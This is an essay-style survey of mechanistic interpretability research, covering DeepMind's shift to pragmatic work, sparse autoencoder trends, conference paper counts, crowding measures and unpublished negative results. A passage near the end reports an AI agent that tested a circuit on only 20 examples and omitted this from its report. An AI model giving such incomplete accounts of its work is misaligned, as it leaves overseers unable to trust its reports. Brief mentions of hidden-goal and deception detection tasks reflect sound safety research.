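Four days after DeepMind's statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI published a personal defense of ambitious interpretability. He focused on debugging, where it helps to know how a system works before trying to fix it. Some readers asked what full understanding would make possible beyond debugging, or doubted that it was achievable. Others were glad that OpenAI and DeepMind were trying different approaches.

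Critics also objected to judging research by its expected payoff. One commenter on DeepMind's post argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance what mechanics and evolution would be good for, let alone promised results within ten years. Smith and his co-authors agreed that curiosity might produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, but disagreed among themselves about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs. They replied that many interpretability researchers already prefer such work, so the next researcher would probably do more good on a practical problem. That argument depends on how people in the field spend their time, and the team admitted it was hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering was overcrowded.

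Full understanding might also stay useful for longer. A theory of how networks represent information might still apply to future AI that works in a completely different way, whereas a steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 would be of little use. The team answered that much existing interpretability work doesn't transfer to new systems either, and that the first dangerous AI systems will probably resemble today's language models if they arrive soon. It accepted that someone who expects a very different kind of AI has more reason to study topics that have stayed relevant across architectures, such as superposition.

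*the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more specifically that proxy tasks select against understanding. Interpretability methods take extra work, yet researchers compare them with simpler methods that don't try to explain anything. If one project explains part of how a model lies but detects lies no better than a plain classifier, and another detects them slightly better without explaining why, a field that judges both by detection will keep the second and drop the first. It will do so even if the first would have led to a much better detector five years later. The essay also argues that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and the model writing the description can invent thoughts that weren't there.

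DeepMind's team had partly anticipated this. Proxy tasks can test understanding directly, for instance through finding a goal hidden in a model or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop the model from deceiving people. These tasks reward explanations, but only until the prediction succeeds. Someone who understands 90 percent of a mechanism may do no better than someone who has found the one important part, so the criticism still applies for anyone who wants a complete account. The verdict on natural language autoencoders is too harsh, though, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents equipped with them beat other methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

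Longtime skeptics complained instead that the change came too late. One had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda, because he doubted it would work. He thanked Nanda for changing course publicly when most people do so quietly, but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the field's deference to a few admired researchers. The team didn't really dispute that others had seen the problems first. It thanked Rohin Shah, a DeepMind colleague, for being right about many of them much earlier, and credited several outside researchers with raising them before it did. It still thought ambitious work had produced useful tools and taught people to work with activations, a skill that Lindsey's group used on Sonnet 4.5.

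Interest in the ambitious goal continues. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that researchers may be able to understand whole networks after all. The Information reported that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, which suggests that OpenAI saw commercial or strategic value in interpretability expertise.

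## Publication counts and dates compared across the directions

In five of the six directions covered so far, a leading group changed what it worked on within two years of the founding paper. The table gives the dates and the intervals between them, which are calculated from months rather than exact days and can be off by a few weeks.

| Direction | Founding paper | Open tools | First strong negative result | Leading group changes course | State in December 2026 |
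|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits in image models | *Zoom In*, March 2020 | Public catalogue of neurons, 2020 | None at the time | Last article, April 2021 (13 months) | Taken up again in October 2026 |
| Circuits in small language models | *A Mathematical Framework*, December 2021 | TransformerLens, 2022 | IOI circuit fails a completeness test, November 2022 | Anthropic turns to superposition, September 2022 (9 months) | Automated, and crowded on familiar tasks |
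| Superposition | *Toy Models*, September 2022 | Hardly needed, since the networks are tiny | Neurons stay polysemantic without superposition, October 2023 | Anthropic turns to sparse autoencoders, October 2023 (13 months) | Background assumption, now disputed |
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | *Towards Monosemanticity*, October 2023 | Gemma Scope, August 2024 | SAE probes rarely beat ordinary ones, February 2025 | DeepMind withdraws, March 2025 (17 months) | Papers continue, mostly from other groups |
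| Attribution graphs | *Circuit Tracing*, March 2025 | circuit-tracer, May 2025 | Cross-layer transcoders skip steps, 2026 | Anthropic announces new priorities, December 2026 (21 months) | Routine tool |
| Practical safety work | *A Pragmatic Vision*, December 2025 | J-lens library, 2026 | None for the approach as a whole | None after 12 months | A priority at DeepMind and Anthropic |

The five completed intervals range from 9 to 21 months, with a median of 13. The sample is small, and several of the dates are judgment calls.

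### How the choice of dates changes the intervals

SAEs have some of the best-documented dates, yet their interval can be anything from 7 months to more than six years.

| Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop paper on sparse sentence embeddings, 2018 | DeepMind's post, March 2025 | More than 6 years |
| *Towards Monosemanticity*, October 2023 | Anthropic's new priorities, December 2026 | 38 months |
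| *Towards Monosemanticity*, October 2023 | DeepMind's post, March 2025 | 17 months |
| Gemma Scope, August 2024 | DeepMind's post, March 2025 | 7 months |

Lamsiyah and colleagues cite the 2018 paper as a precedent. It is a poor starting point here, because several groups took up the question only in 2023.

The end date is harder to choose. The 17 months measure how long one major group took to leave, since DeepMind's team didn't found the direction. Anthropic founded it, and published its first attribution graphs in the month DeepMind withdrew. Anthropic also moved on after 17 months if those graphs are a separate direction, but it stayed until at least December 2026 if transcoders are just another kind of sparse dictionary. The interval was shortest for outsiders who waited for DeepMind's free dictionaries, because DeepMind's team stopped trying to improve the method seven months after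 releasing them.

Other intervals in the table depend just as much on the choice of end date. Anthropic never announced that it had finished with circuits in small language models, so the table ends that interval in the month it published *Toy Models of Superposition*. Neel Nanda didn't stop recommending his list of problems in the area until July 2024, and using that date would lengthen the interval from 9 months to 31. The interval for attribution graphs would shrink from 21 months to 8 if it ended in November 2025, the date of the last known post about them on Anthropic's site.

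The table also leaves out directions that never became well known. Including an idea that one group tried for three months and dropped would shorten the typical interval. Including linear probing would lengthen it, since researchers have used probes for about a decade, but no single group founded or left that line of work.

Free tools for SAEs came out 10 months after the founding paper, compared with 2 months for attribution graphs. The gap was shorter for attribution graphs partly because the first public graphs could reuse transcoders from Gemma Scope. A new direction that builds on an old one can become crowded faster, although two cases are not enough to establish a trend.

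### Mechanistic interpretability at five conferences

These dates don't show how many people followed the leading groups. The largest conference count is in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, which Rasul Khanbayov and Hasan Kurban of Hamad Bin Khalifa University published in June 2026. They collected 80,814 papers from the main programmes of ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2017 and 2025. A program extracted key phrases from each paper's title and any author-supplied keywords, then merged variants of the same term.

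| Year | All papers | Papers on mechanistic interpretability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12,121 | 13 | 0.11% |
| 2024 | 14,399 | 27 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 100 | 0.51% |

The number of conference papers on mechanistic interpretability grew 7.7-fold in two years. The total number of papers at those conferences grew by 63 percent, so the topic's share grew 4.7-fold, but only to about one paper in 200.

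Khanbayov and Kurban think the topic could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. If the conferences keep growing as they did in 2025 and the topic's share of papers stays the same, it will reach about 190. Reaching even 300 would therefore require its share to rise by more than half.

### An early-warning rule and its record

Khanbayov and Kurban also looked for signs that a topic is about to grow rapidly. Their rule flags a topic that meets four conditions:

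- It first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
- It grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

They set these thresholds with data up to 2021 and applied the rule to the 223 topics with at least 10 papers in 2022. Then they checked which of them had at least tripled in any of the next three years.

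| | Tripled | Did not triple | Share that tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 | 27% |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 7% |
| All topics | 30 | 193 | 13.5% |

A flagged topic was twice as likely to triple as one picked at random from the whole list, but 52 of the 71 flagged topics didn't triple. Federated learning, for example, peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 level, and offline reinforcement learning at 1.6 times.

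Tripling is also an easier threshold to meet than it sounds. The conferences accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic that kept the same share of papers would have grown by the same factor. The comparison still depends on the field's overall growth because it uses raw numbers of papers, although Khanbayov and Kurban argue that comparing each topic with its own earlier count avoids this.

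The test wasn't completely blind either. The researchers took the idea for the four conditions from five earlier successes, including large language models and a 3D graphics method called Gaussian splatting. Both surged during the years they later used to test the rule. The thresholds came from older data, but the researchers already knew what some successful topics looked like.

The rule missed "interpretability" itself, which grew 4.4-fold. The rule requires a topic to be new, and this one had appeared in the data before 2020. The same requirement would exclude any old idea that comes back, as circuits in image models did in 2026.

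Khanbayov and Kurban turn the rule into advice for researchers choosing a direction. They recommend topics that are new, grew at least 2.5-fold in the latest year, appear at several conferences and have "a clear foundational paper trail". This differs slightly from the rule they tested, because it drops the limits on a topic's size and adds a condition their program didn't measure. They report that it fits every past case they examined, but acknowledge that the same cases had shaped it.

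Mechanistic interpretability and 125 other topics met all four of the original conditions in 2025. If the rule is right as often as before, about 34 of the 126 will triple.

Growth may also be the wrong thing for a newcomer to look for, because a rule that predicts more papers can't distinguish a direction with many open questions from one where many people are answering the same question. In Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey, SAE studies rose from 1 in 2023 to 18 in 2024, so the rule would probably have flagged SAEs at the end of 2024. It would have correctly predicted growth, since the survey's figure for 2026 is already more than three times the 2024 figure. But three months after the end of 2024, DeepMind's team announced that it was leaving the direction. The survey wasn't designed to measure growth, so this is only an illustration.

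### From 23 papers a year to a library of 13,000

Estimates of the field's size depend heavily on how researchers search for it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 23 publications for 2024 in the Web of Science database, up from 9 for 2023 and 3 for 2022. A search for "mechanistic interpretation" together with "machine learning" returned only 5 for 2024. The database had 1,963 publications on explainable AI that year, about 85 times as many as on mechanistic interpretability.

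A broader search would find some of the relevant papers that this one missed, but also more irrelevant ones. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report 24 papers from a search on 17 April 2025, but their yearly figures for 2022 to 2024 add up to 35.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger number, about 13,000 papers and blog posts. These form the library for the paper's AI system, which designs and runs interpretability experiments. A language model sorted them by the part of the network studied, the method and the application. Three people checked 100 random records and found more than 90 percent of them accurate.

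The 13,000 publications cover many years, so they aren't comparable with the 23 from 2024. Most of the difference probably comes from the broader definition used by Wang and Fang's team, which includes probing, steering and gradient-based methods. Many of these come from researchers who never used the word "mechanistic". Both narrow counts show the number of papers at least doubling every year.

### Counting by direction

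None of these counts separates SAEs from circuits or attribution graphs. The best comparison between directions is *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual list of safety research. The 2025 edition divides interpretability into 14 categories with 202 entries in total, though some papers may appear in more than one category.

| Category | Outputs listed in 2025 |
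|---|---|
| Sparse coding, mainly SAEs | 44 |
| Reverse engineering, mainly circuits | 33 |
| Activation engineering, or steering | 15 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 11 |
| Monitoring concepts | 11 |
| Model diffing, or comparing a model before and after further training | 9 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 |

Sparse coding was the largest category in the year DeepMind withdrew from it. The review's *Sparse Coding* page estimates that 50 to 100 researchers produced 44 outputs. Its *Pragmatic interpretability* page estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers produced three, so sparse coding had roughly nine times as many outputs per researcher.

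The low count for "pragmatic interpretability" leaves out most practical work, which the review put under other headings. Hardly anyone could have used that label before DeepMind's team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on 1 December 2025. The review covered the year to 30 November, and its compilers included the paper as an exception. Steering, lie detectors, concept monitoring and model diffing together have 46 outputs, slightly more than sparse coding. Practical work was therefore either the largest part of interpretability in 2025 or one of the smallest, depending on which categories one combines.

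Even the three outputs are hard to classify. One is the auditing exercise in which teams searched for a model's hidden goal, using SAEs among other methods. The estimate of 30 to 60 people is less convincing because the page's list of researchers includes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers.

The earlier editions allow only a loose comparison. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists 17 outputs on SAEs and estimates 10 to 50 researchers. The rise from 17 to 44 is an unreliable measure of growth because the 2024 list was meant to include only "some outputs". One of the 17 is a company, Goodfire, and two others are OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and the web page announcing it. The compilers also spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025, when they went through every alignment preprint they could find as well. The 2023 edition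 has no separate entry for SAEs. It estimates, with a question mark, that about 80 people were working on ambitious interpretability.

All three editions contain known errors. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the 2023 edition, credited a researcher with $68,000, but he commented that he had received no grant. The 2024 edition listed one small project as having 1 to 10 people, and its leader told the compilers that it had averaged two. In 2025 a group complained that the review had given three of the group's outputs titles that didn't exist and listed a critique with a placeholder for a link. These errors are minor, but they were found because the people listed happened to read their own entries. Nobody has checked the interpretability categories as a whole.

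Larger mistakes can occur when a program does the counting. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which sorted leading companies' safety papers by subject, had to be reissued because faulty code had left out relevant papers.

### What the counts leave out

The conference count omits all six founding papers in the table at the start of this section. *Zoom In* appeared in Distill, four others on Anthropic's site, and *A Pragmatic Vision* on a forum. The count also omits DeepMind's post about leaving SAEs. Even the 13,000 documents behind *Mechanist* include few forum posts, because their blog material comes mainly from Anthropic and Goodfire.

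Khanbayov and Kurban also exclude workshops, where new or negative results often appear first. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites the study that compared SAEs with partly random ones as a paper from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2026. A count of main-programme papers for 2026 would omit that study, although it raised doubts about much of the SAE literature.

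The choice of labels can change a total by a factor of two or three. Khanbayov and Kurban found about 595 papers in 2025 under the single label "reinforcement learning", but 1,202 when they included related labels such as "offline reinforcement learning". For language models, the count rose from 1,296 to 3,720. The count of 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability uses a single label, so it could omit papers on SAEs or steering that don't use the phrase, and the true number might be several hundred.

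Counting papers by specific label can show one direction replacing another. At CVPR, papers on neural radiance fields, a way to build 3D scenes from photographs, peaked at 31 in 2023. Papers on Gaussian splatting, which does a similar job, appeared in 2024 and reached about 38 in 2025. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for SAEs, transcoders and circuits.

Publication delays hide recent changes. Four of the five conferences had closed submissions for 2025 before DeepMind's post appeared in late March, and NeurIPS closed in May. Almost all the work in the record 2025 count therefore began before the post. Any effect of the post would first appear in the 2026 figures.

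Delays also distort the dates in the SAE survey, which lists Cunningham and colleagues' paper under 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-4 paper under 2025, each a year after it became public. Using these dates to measure the time from founding paper to withdrawal would place OpenAI's paper, a major one on SAEs, in the same year that DeepMind withdrew.

Citations are slower still. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) counted papers, authors and citations in five areas of AI and found that citations peaked in 2020 and then fell. It suggests that lockdowns may have disrupted research, although the number of papers kept growing that year. If the count assigns citations to the year the cited paper appeared, a simpler explanation is that newer papers have had less time to collect them. Counting this way would make any recent research direction appear to be fading.

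### How a rising total can hide an exit

Suppose two leading groups write 10 of a direction's 20 papers in one year. The next year they write 2, while students and smaller groups write 48. The total has risen from 20 to 50, but the leading groups have cut their output by 80 percent, so the people who best understand the method's problems may already have left.

This can easily happen in interpretability because the leading groups are small. In April 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team wrote on the *Transformer Circuits Thread* that it had 17 members, a significant fraction of all jobs in the field. The 2024 Shallow Review estimated that more than 100 people worked on mechanistic interpretability. If a team of 17 dropped a direction, a few dozen newcomers would more than make up for its papers, but they couldn't as easily replace its access to the internals of new Claude models.

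Khanbayov and Kurban write that some subtopics in reinforcement learning replaced others while the total kept rising. By contrast, they describe mechanistic interpretability as growing "with no analogous topic declining to compensate". In the same year, DeepMind and Anthropic were moving away from SAEs.

Researchers' accounts can show crowding before publication counts do. In *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year*, which reports practitioners' views on changes since September 2023, Nanda described SAEs as a "really big deal" and the focus of many of the top teams, though he thought their value was not yet conclusively proven. The five conferences published only 27 papers on all of mechanistic interpretability in 2024, so the topic would have looked tiny and uncrowded to someone relying on those counts.

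### Measures that would separate growth from crowding

Several measures could help show whether a growing direction is also crowded.

The share of new authors is the easiest to calculate. It is the number of authors in a given year who have never published on the direction before, divided by all its authors that year. A high share could mean either growth or crowding, so it should be read alongside the return rate, which is the fraction of the previous year's authors who publish again. Suppose 45 of this year's 60 authors are new. If the other 15 were among 20 authors last year, most people are staying and newcomers are joining them. If they were among 60, three-quarters of last year's authors have left. The return rate is worth calculating separately for the groups that wrote the founding papers and built the most used tools.

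Overlap between papers is closer to the definition of crowding. A language model can turn each abstract into a vector *v*, placing papers on similar subjects near each other. For each paper, one finds the distance to the most similar earlier paper:

*d*(*i*) = min ‖*v*(*i*) − *v*(*j*)‖,

where *j* runs over the papers from, say, the previous 12 months. If the typical *d* falls as the direction grows, new papers are adding less variety. There is a trap, though. The more papers there are, the closer the nearest one will be, even if everyone chooses subjects at random. A fair comparison would use the same number of randomly chosen papers from each year.

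In *Mechanist*, Wang and Fang's team applied a related measure, the average distance of a set of vectors from their center, to research ideas generated by AI systems rather than to published papers. It would be a poor test for crowding because duplicates can score as more diverse than distinct papers. For example, two pairs of duplicate papers at positions 0, 0, 4 and 4 on a line have an average distance from the center of 2, while four different papers at 0, 1, 3 and 4 have an average of only 1.5. The nearest-paper distance ranks the two sets correctly if each paper is compared with all the rest, with an average of 0 for the duplicates and 1 for the others.

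Near-simultaneous papers are a more direct sign of overlap. In September 2025, *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) and a preprint from another group, *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, both proposed dictionaries whose latents are either on or off. Several groups also released papers on how to evaluate SAEs within 14 months: *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. These papers may use quite different tests, so judging how much they overlap would require reading them. It would be useful to count how many times per year separate groups post nearly the same method within 60 days of each other.

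Time to half the peak measures how quickly a direction becomes crowded. It runs from the founding paper to the first year with at least half as many papers as the busiest year. In Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey, the busiest year so far is 2026, with 66 studies. The annual count first passed half of that, 33, in 2025, two years after the founding papers. This result would change only if a later year had more than 106 studies. The measure's main weakness is that nobody can be sure of the peak until it has passed, which is too late to help anyone choose a direction.

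Nobody seems to have calculated any of these measures for individual directions within mechanistic interpretability. The closest is probably the count of authors in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, but it covers five broad areas of AI, and the available figures don't separate new authors from returning ones. Much of the data is already public. Khanbayov and Kurban have released their code and their topic labels for all 80,814 papers, and Lamsiyah's team has released a register of its 138 studies. Someone would still need to add preprints and forum posts and sort the papers by direction instead of by the words in their titles.

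## Negative results that were never published

Publication counts also miss work that nobody wrote up. Researchers tend to publish only the experiments that worked, which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called the file-drawer problem in 1979. A student in mechanistic interpretability can therefore spend months on an idea that several groups have already tried and dropped. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) compares this with being beaten to a successful result. A researcher who is beaten to a result finds out when the other paper is published, but one who repeats an unpublished failure may never learn that anyone tried it before.

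Unpublished failures also make a research direction look healthier than it is, because readers can only judge it by the attempts they see.

### An invented example

Suppose 20 groups try a new idea and it works for 5 of them, a success rate of 25 percent. If researchers publish 80 percent of the successes and 20 percent of the failures, readers see 4 successes and 3 failures. The idea seems to work 57 percent of the time, although every published result is correct.

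The size of the distortion depends on how the two publication rates compare:

apparent odds = true odds × (*s* / *f*)

*s* and *f* are the shares of successes and failures that researchers publish. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The true odds are 5/15, or 1/3, and *s*/*f* is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the apparent odds are 1/3 × 4 = 4/3.

Readers who see 4 successes and 3 failures can't calculate the true success rate unless they know *s*/*f*. The table gives the true rate for several values of *s*/*f*.

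| Publication rate of successes compared with failures | True success rate |
|---|---|
| The same | 57% |
| 2 times as high | 40% |
| 4 times as high | 25% |
| 16 times as high | 8% |

If each attempt takes three months, the 12 unpublished failures add up to three years of work that nobody else can learn from, including AI systems that do research. The library that *Mechanist* uses to design experiments, for example, can't include failures that nobody posted. Lee suspects that language models overestimate how often experiments succeed because they learn from a literature full of successes. Lee proposes checking this by having models predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, but hasn't run the test.

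### Nanda's reasons for the SAE decision

The best evidence that less visible failures affect decisions in interpretability is in the comments on DeepMind's March 2025 post about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The post centered on one study, in which SAEs did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests. In an exchange that Sam Marks copied there from X, Neel Nanda said that this study was only part of the reason he had changed his mind.

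Several other attempts to use SAEs for practical tasks had failed, including other difficult probing tasks and unlearning, which means making a model forget something. The few successes seemed niche or contrived, or were limited to discovering things. Nanda wrote that if SAEs were awesome, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". Researchers had also found more and more problems with SAEs themselves, such as missing features and latents that often fail to respond when they should.

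He found it awkward to present this overall judgment alongside a study that had contributed only part of it, and his team disagreed about how much the study should count. Someone who read only the study might think that a single experiment had settled the matter and that a better result on the same test would reverse the decision.

Nanda didn't say how many attempts had failed or how many remained unpublished. Other groups published some related failures. Farrell and colleagues reported negative results on unlearning, and their setup later became one of the tests in SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, so later researchers could measure their progress against those results.

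Another researcher, who had worked on the project's initial experiments, said they had lost some confidence in interpretability more broadly and had since done little mechanistic work. Researchers probably make decisions like this often, and most have no reason to announce them.

### Failures in progress updates

DeepMind's team also published some of its failures deliberately. In 2024 Google DeepMind posted a progress update made up of results that didn't yet meet the team's standard for a paper. They included several disappointments:

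- Anthropic had proposed "ghost grads", an addition to SAE training meant to revive latents that never become active. DeepMind's team found that it worked less well than the existing method, which resets those latents. A modified version was competitive, but the team saw no compelling reason to switch.
- The team tried to test SAEs on compressed models from Tracr, a program that builds transformers to carry out a known algorithm. It ran into a range of difficulties and concluded that compressing these models without changing the algorithm might be very hard.
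- It also trained SAEs on a network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, but found the network too simple to stand in for a language model.

Any of these notes could save a student some weeks of work, though none would be likely to make a conference paper by itself.

The longer version, Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, shows how selective reporting can mislead even when every reported result is true. Arthur Conmy and Nanda wanted to know whether SAEs could improve steering in GPT-2 XL. They started with a vector that makes the model write angrily, computed by subtracting its activations on "Calm" from those on "Anger". A single SAE latent for anger steered the model better than the whole vector.

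They then tried a vector that makes the model talk about weddings. When they kept only the latents that looked relevant, the vector became much worse. Some of the latents that mattered came from the sentence they had subtracted, "I do not talk about weddings constantly", and they weren't sure why. Removing directions related to blank spaces did improve the original vector. If they had published only the anger experiment, readers would probably have expected the method to work as well for other subjects.

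Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* also contain work that will never become a paper, as the introduction to the June 2026 issue still states. But that notice refers to minor results, which are not necessarily failures. The November 2025 issue, for instance, mainly reports a successful explanation of why Claude 3.5 Haiku picks wrong answers when a user states a harmful intention.

That report does include some ideas that didn't work. The researchers considered whether attention heads still select the right answer and a later part of the model reverses that choice, but the heads' attention patterns ruled this out. They also found that weakening a "harm detection" feature on the right answer didn't consistently solve the problem. A shorter paper could easily have left out both results.

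These updates show that both companies have results that don't appear in papers. Readers can't estimate a failure rate from the updates, because the teams chose which results to include.

### The Shallow Review's graveyard

The closest thing to a public list of abandoned safety research is in the annual Shallow Review. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has a "Graveyard" section for work known to be inactive and another section for organizations with no public output that year. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the compilers checked most of these cases with the people involved.

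Neither the 2025 graveyard nor the section on organizations without output appears to contain an interpretability direction. The graveyard includes half of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, and an agenda called "Science of Evals". The other section includes Conjecture, for its work on "cognitive software", and Coordinal Research.

Most entries in the graveyard of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* are organizations or teams, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and OpenAI's Superalignment team. The graveyard also includes David Krueger's lab at Cambridge. But the review lists his lab at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, as active and credits it with a paper on SAEs, so an entry may mean only that a researcher has moved.

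The 2025 edition still lists sparse coding, the category that includes SAEs, as active, and includes DeepMind's post among the critiques of it. This is reasonable, since other groups were publishing plenty of work on SAEs. But a direction stays out of the graveyard as long as anyone keeps publishing on it, so the graveyard doesn't show which directions leading groups have left. The compilers also rely on public information, so they can't list an attempt that nobody mentioned publicly.

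### What other fields have measured

Nobody seems to have measured how often researchers publish failed machine-learning experiments. Lee cites an estimate from the social sciences by Franco and colleagues, who studied experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the experiments that found no effect.

In psychology, some journals accept registered reports, which they commit to publishing before anyone knows the result. Scheel and colleagues, also cited by Lee, found that 96 percent of 152 ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44 percent of 71 registered reports. If selective publication alone explained this gap, researchers would have to publish positive results at about 30 times the rate of negative ones. At that ratio, the invented idea that works for a quarter of the groups would appear to work in 91 percent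 of published results.

The real ratio is probably lower. Researchers may prefer registered reports for ideas they doubt, and some who write ordinary papers may turn a negative result into a positive one by changing the analysis.

In machine learning, the best-documented case of unpublished negative results is research on solving equations that describe fluids. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 82 articles and found that 93 percent claimed to beat standard numerical methods. Of those, 79 percent had compared their method with a weak alternative. The review also found anecdotal and statistical evidence that researchers were leaving negative results unpublished or presenting them as positive.

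The problem extends beyond fluids to medical imaging. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) examined papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference in the field. More than 80 percent of the papers on classifying images or outlining objects in them claimed that their method outperformed others, but only 13 percent of the classification papers and 10 percent of the outlining papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

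SAE research had a similar problem with weak comparisons. Some reported advantages shrank once researchers tried well-designed simple methods. But none of these figures is a publication rate for interpretability, where many papers don't claim to outperform other methods.

### Workshops, and the failures they attract

Researchers have been asking for more negative results for years. Computer-vision researchers held a workshop on them in 2017, and Borji (2017) argued in *Negative Results in Computer Vision* that the field had paid them too little attention. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) made a similar case for machine learning as a whole in their position paper *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*. They describe two workshops on the subject, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" and "Insights from Negative Results in NLP". But an online journal for negative results had seen little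 activity in recent years, so providing a place to publish them isn't enough to get people to write them up.

Karl and colleagues distinguish between negative results where a new method fails to beat existing ones and those where an established method does worse than expected. They think researchers publish the second kind more often. Such results can be very influential, as when a 1994 paper on why certain networks were hard to train led to a better design.

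The well-known negative results in interpretability are mostly of this second kind. DeepMind's post, the comparison with partly random SAEs and the failed replication of the J-lens all tested methods that were already popular. A moderator promoted DeepMind's post on the forum, partly because it reported negative results. A student whose new SAE variant is slightly worse than the old one can expect much less interest. The visible criticism of popular methods therefore gives little indication of how many new ideas have failed.

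### Why researchers stay silent

*Reproducibility*, a 2025 paper on AI governance, lists several reasons why negative results go unpublished. Reviewers reject them, other researchers rarely cite them, writing them up takes time away from other projects, and funders prefer positive outcomes. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) adds that authors are also reluctant to report failures, and may leave them out even when reporting a related positive result, for fear of making that result look less valuable. It is hard to tell how much of the non-publication is due to authors and how much to reviewers.

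Competition may make researchers even less likely to publish negative results. Karl and colleagues cite an economic model by Bobtcheff and colleagues in which competing researchers benefit from sharing failures, as long as the winner doesn't take everything. In a crowded direction, where several groups are racing towards the same result, a group that shares its failures could help its rivals win. But groups in crowded directions are also the most likely to repeat one another's failures.

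Companies have further reasons not to publish failures. Lee mentions intellectual property and competitive risk as unsolved obstacles. When a company's interpretability team says nothing about a method, outsiders can't tell whether the method failed, was never tried or works well enough to keep private.

Researchers may also doubt that a failure means anything, since an idea might fail because of a bug or a badly chosen setting rather than because it is wrong. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) gives an example from detecting faked images. One design seemed to do worse than its competitors until the researchers changed how they trained it. But with matched training, they also found no detectable benefit from the design's special components, so a careful comparison can remove an apparent success as well as an apparent failure.

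Mistakes in execution also occur in interpretability. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to explain how a model predicts several tokens in a row. The agent tested its circuit on only the first 20 examples and didn't mention this in its report. The circuit scored better when a second system used the full dataset, so a reader of the original report could have underestimated it. We can't infer from this one case involving an AI agent how often human researchers make such mistakes.

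### Failures that don't need a paper

Publishing every failure would make the useful ones harder to find. Lee distinguishes between flawed experiments, sound experiments that find nothing, and cases where nobody can tell which applies. Sound experiments are almost always worth reporting, but flawed ones are only if other people are likely to make the same mistake. Readers may learn nothing from a preliminary run that never worked properly.

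DeepMind's study of harmful requests was partly inconclusive. It showed that the available SAEs did worse than a simple probe, but the team couldn't tell whether the SAEs had missed the concept or the model didn't represent it as a single concept. The result was still useful for choosing between the two tools.

Karl and colleagues also see little point in publishing a failure that everyone would have predicted, and they don't think negative results should make up most of the literature. They want authors to explain why a method failed, or at least suggest how to find out. For many small failures in interpretability, a few paragraphs and some code would be enough. Researchers could describe what they tried, which model they used and what would have counted as success.

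Lee argues that researchers used to have good reason to leave failed experiments unpublished, because repeating an experiment could take less effort than searching for a record of it. Language models can now search large collections quickly, which makes short notes on failures more useful, although someone still has to write them.

### Estimating the number

The number of unpublished results in mechanistic interpretability is unknown. There doesn't seem to be even a rough estimate.

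An easy first step would be to count the negative results that researchers do publish. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) used language models to study how well authors documented their work, starting from 56,800 papers from five conferences. The same approach could identify papers, forum posts and appendices that report negative results in interpretability, but it would miss results that were never published.

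To find that work, a survey has to start from projects people began rather than papers they finished. Mentorship programs are a good place to look because their organizers know which projects students started. Researchers could survey everyone in a given year's group about what they tried, when they stopped, whether it worked and where they reported it. That would give direct estimates of *s* and *f*. The survey should include people who have left the field, since they may have had more failures than those who stayed.

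Some people will forget projects or not reply. If mentors and students list failures separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of the total:

total ≈ (mentors' list × students' list) / failures on both lists

Suppose mentors list 40 failed projects, students list 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The estimated total number of failed projects is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The two lists together contain 58 different projects, so about 42 are missing from both. The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a project more likely to appear on the other. Memorable failures would probably appear on both, in which case the true total would be higher than 100.

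A registry wouldn't rely on memory, because researchers would enter their question, method and measure of success when they started, then add the outcome later. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) recommends a stricter version, registered reports, partly because feedback before an expensive experiment can save computing costs. Karl and colleagues note that registering studies in advance hasn't caught on in machine learning, and suspect that researchers need more freedom to change their plans. An interpretability registry should therefore let people revise an entry as long as the earlier versions remain visible.

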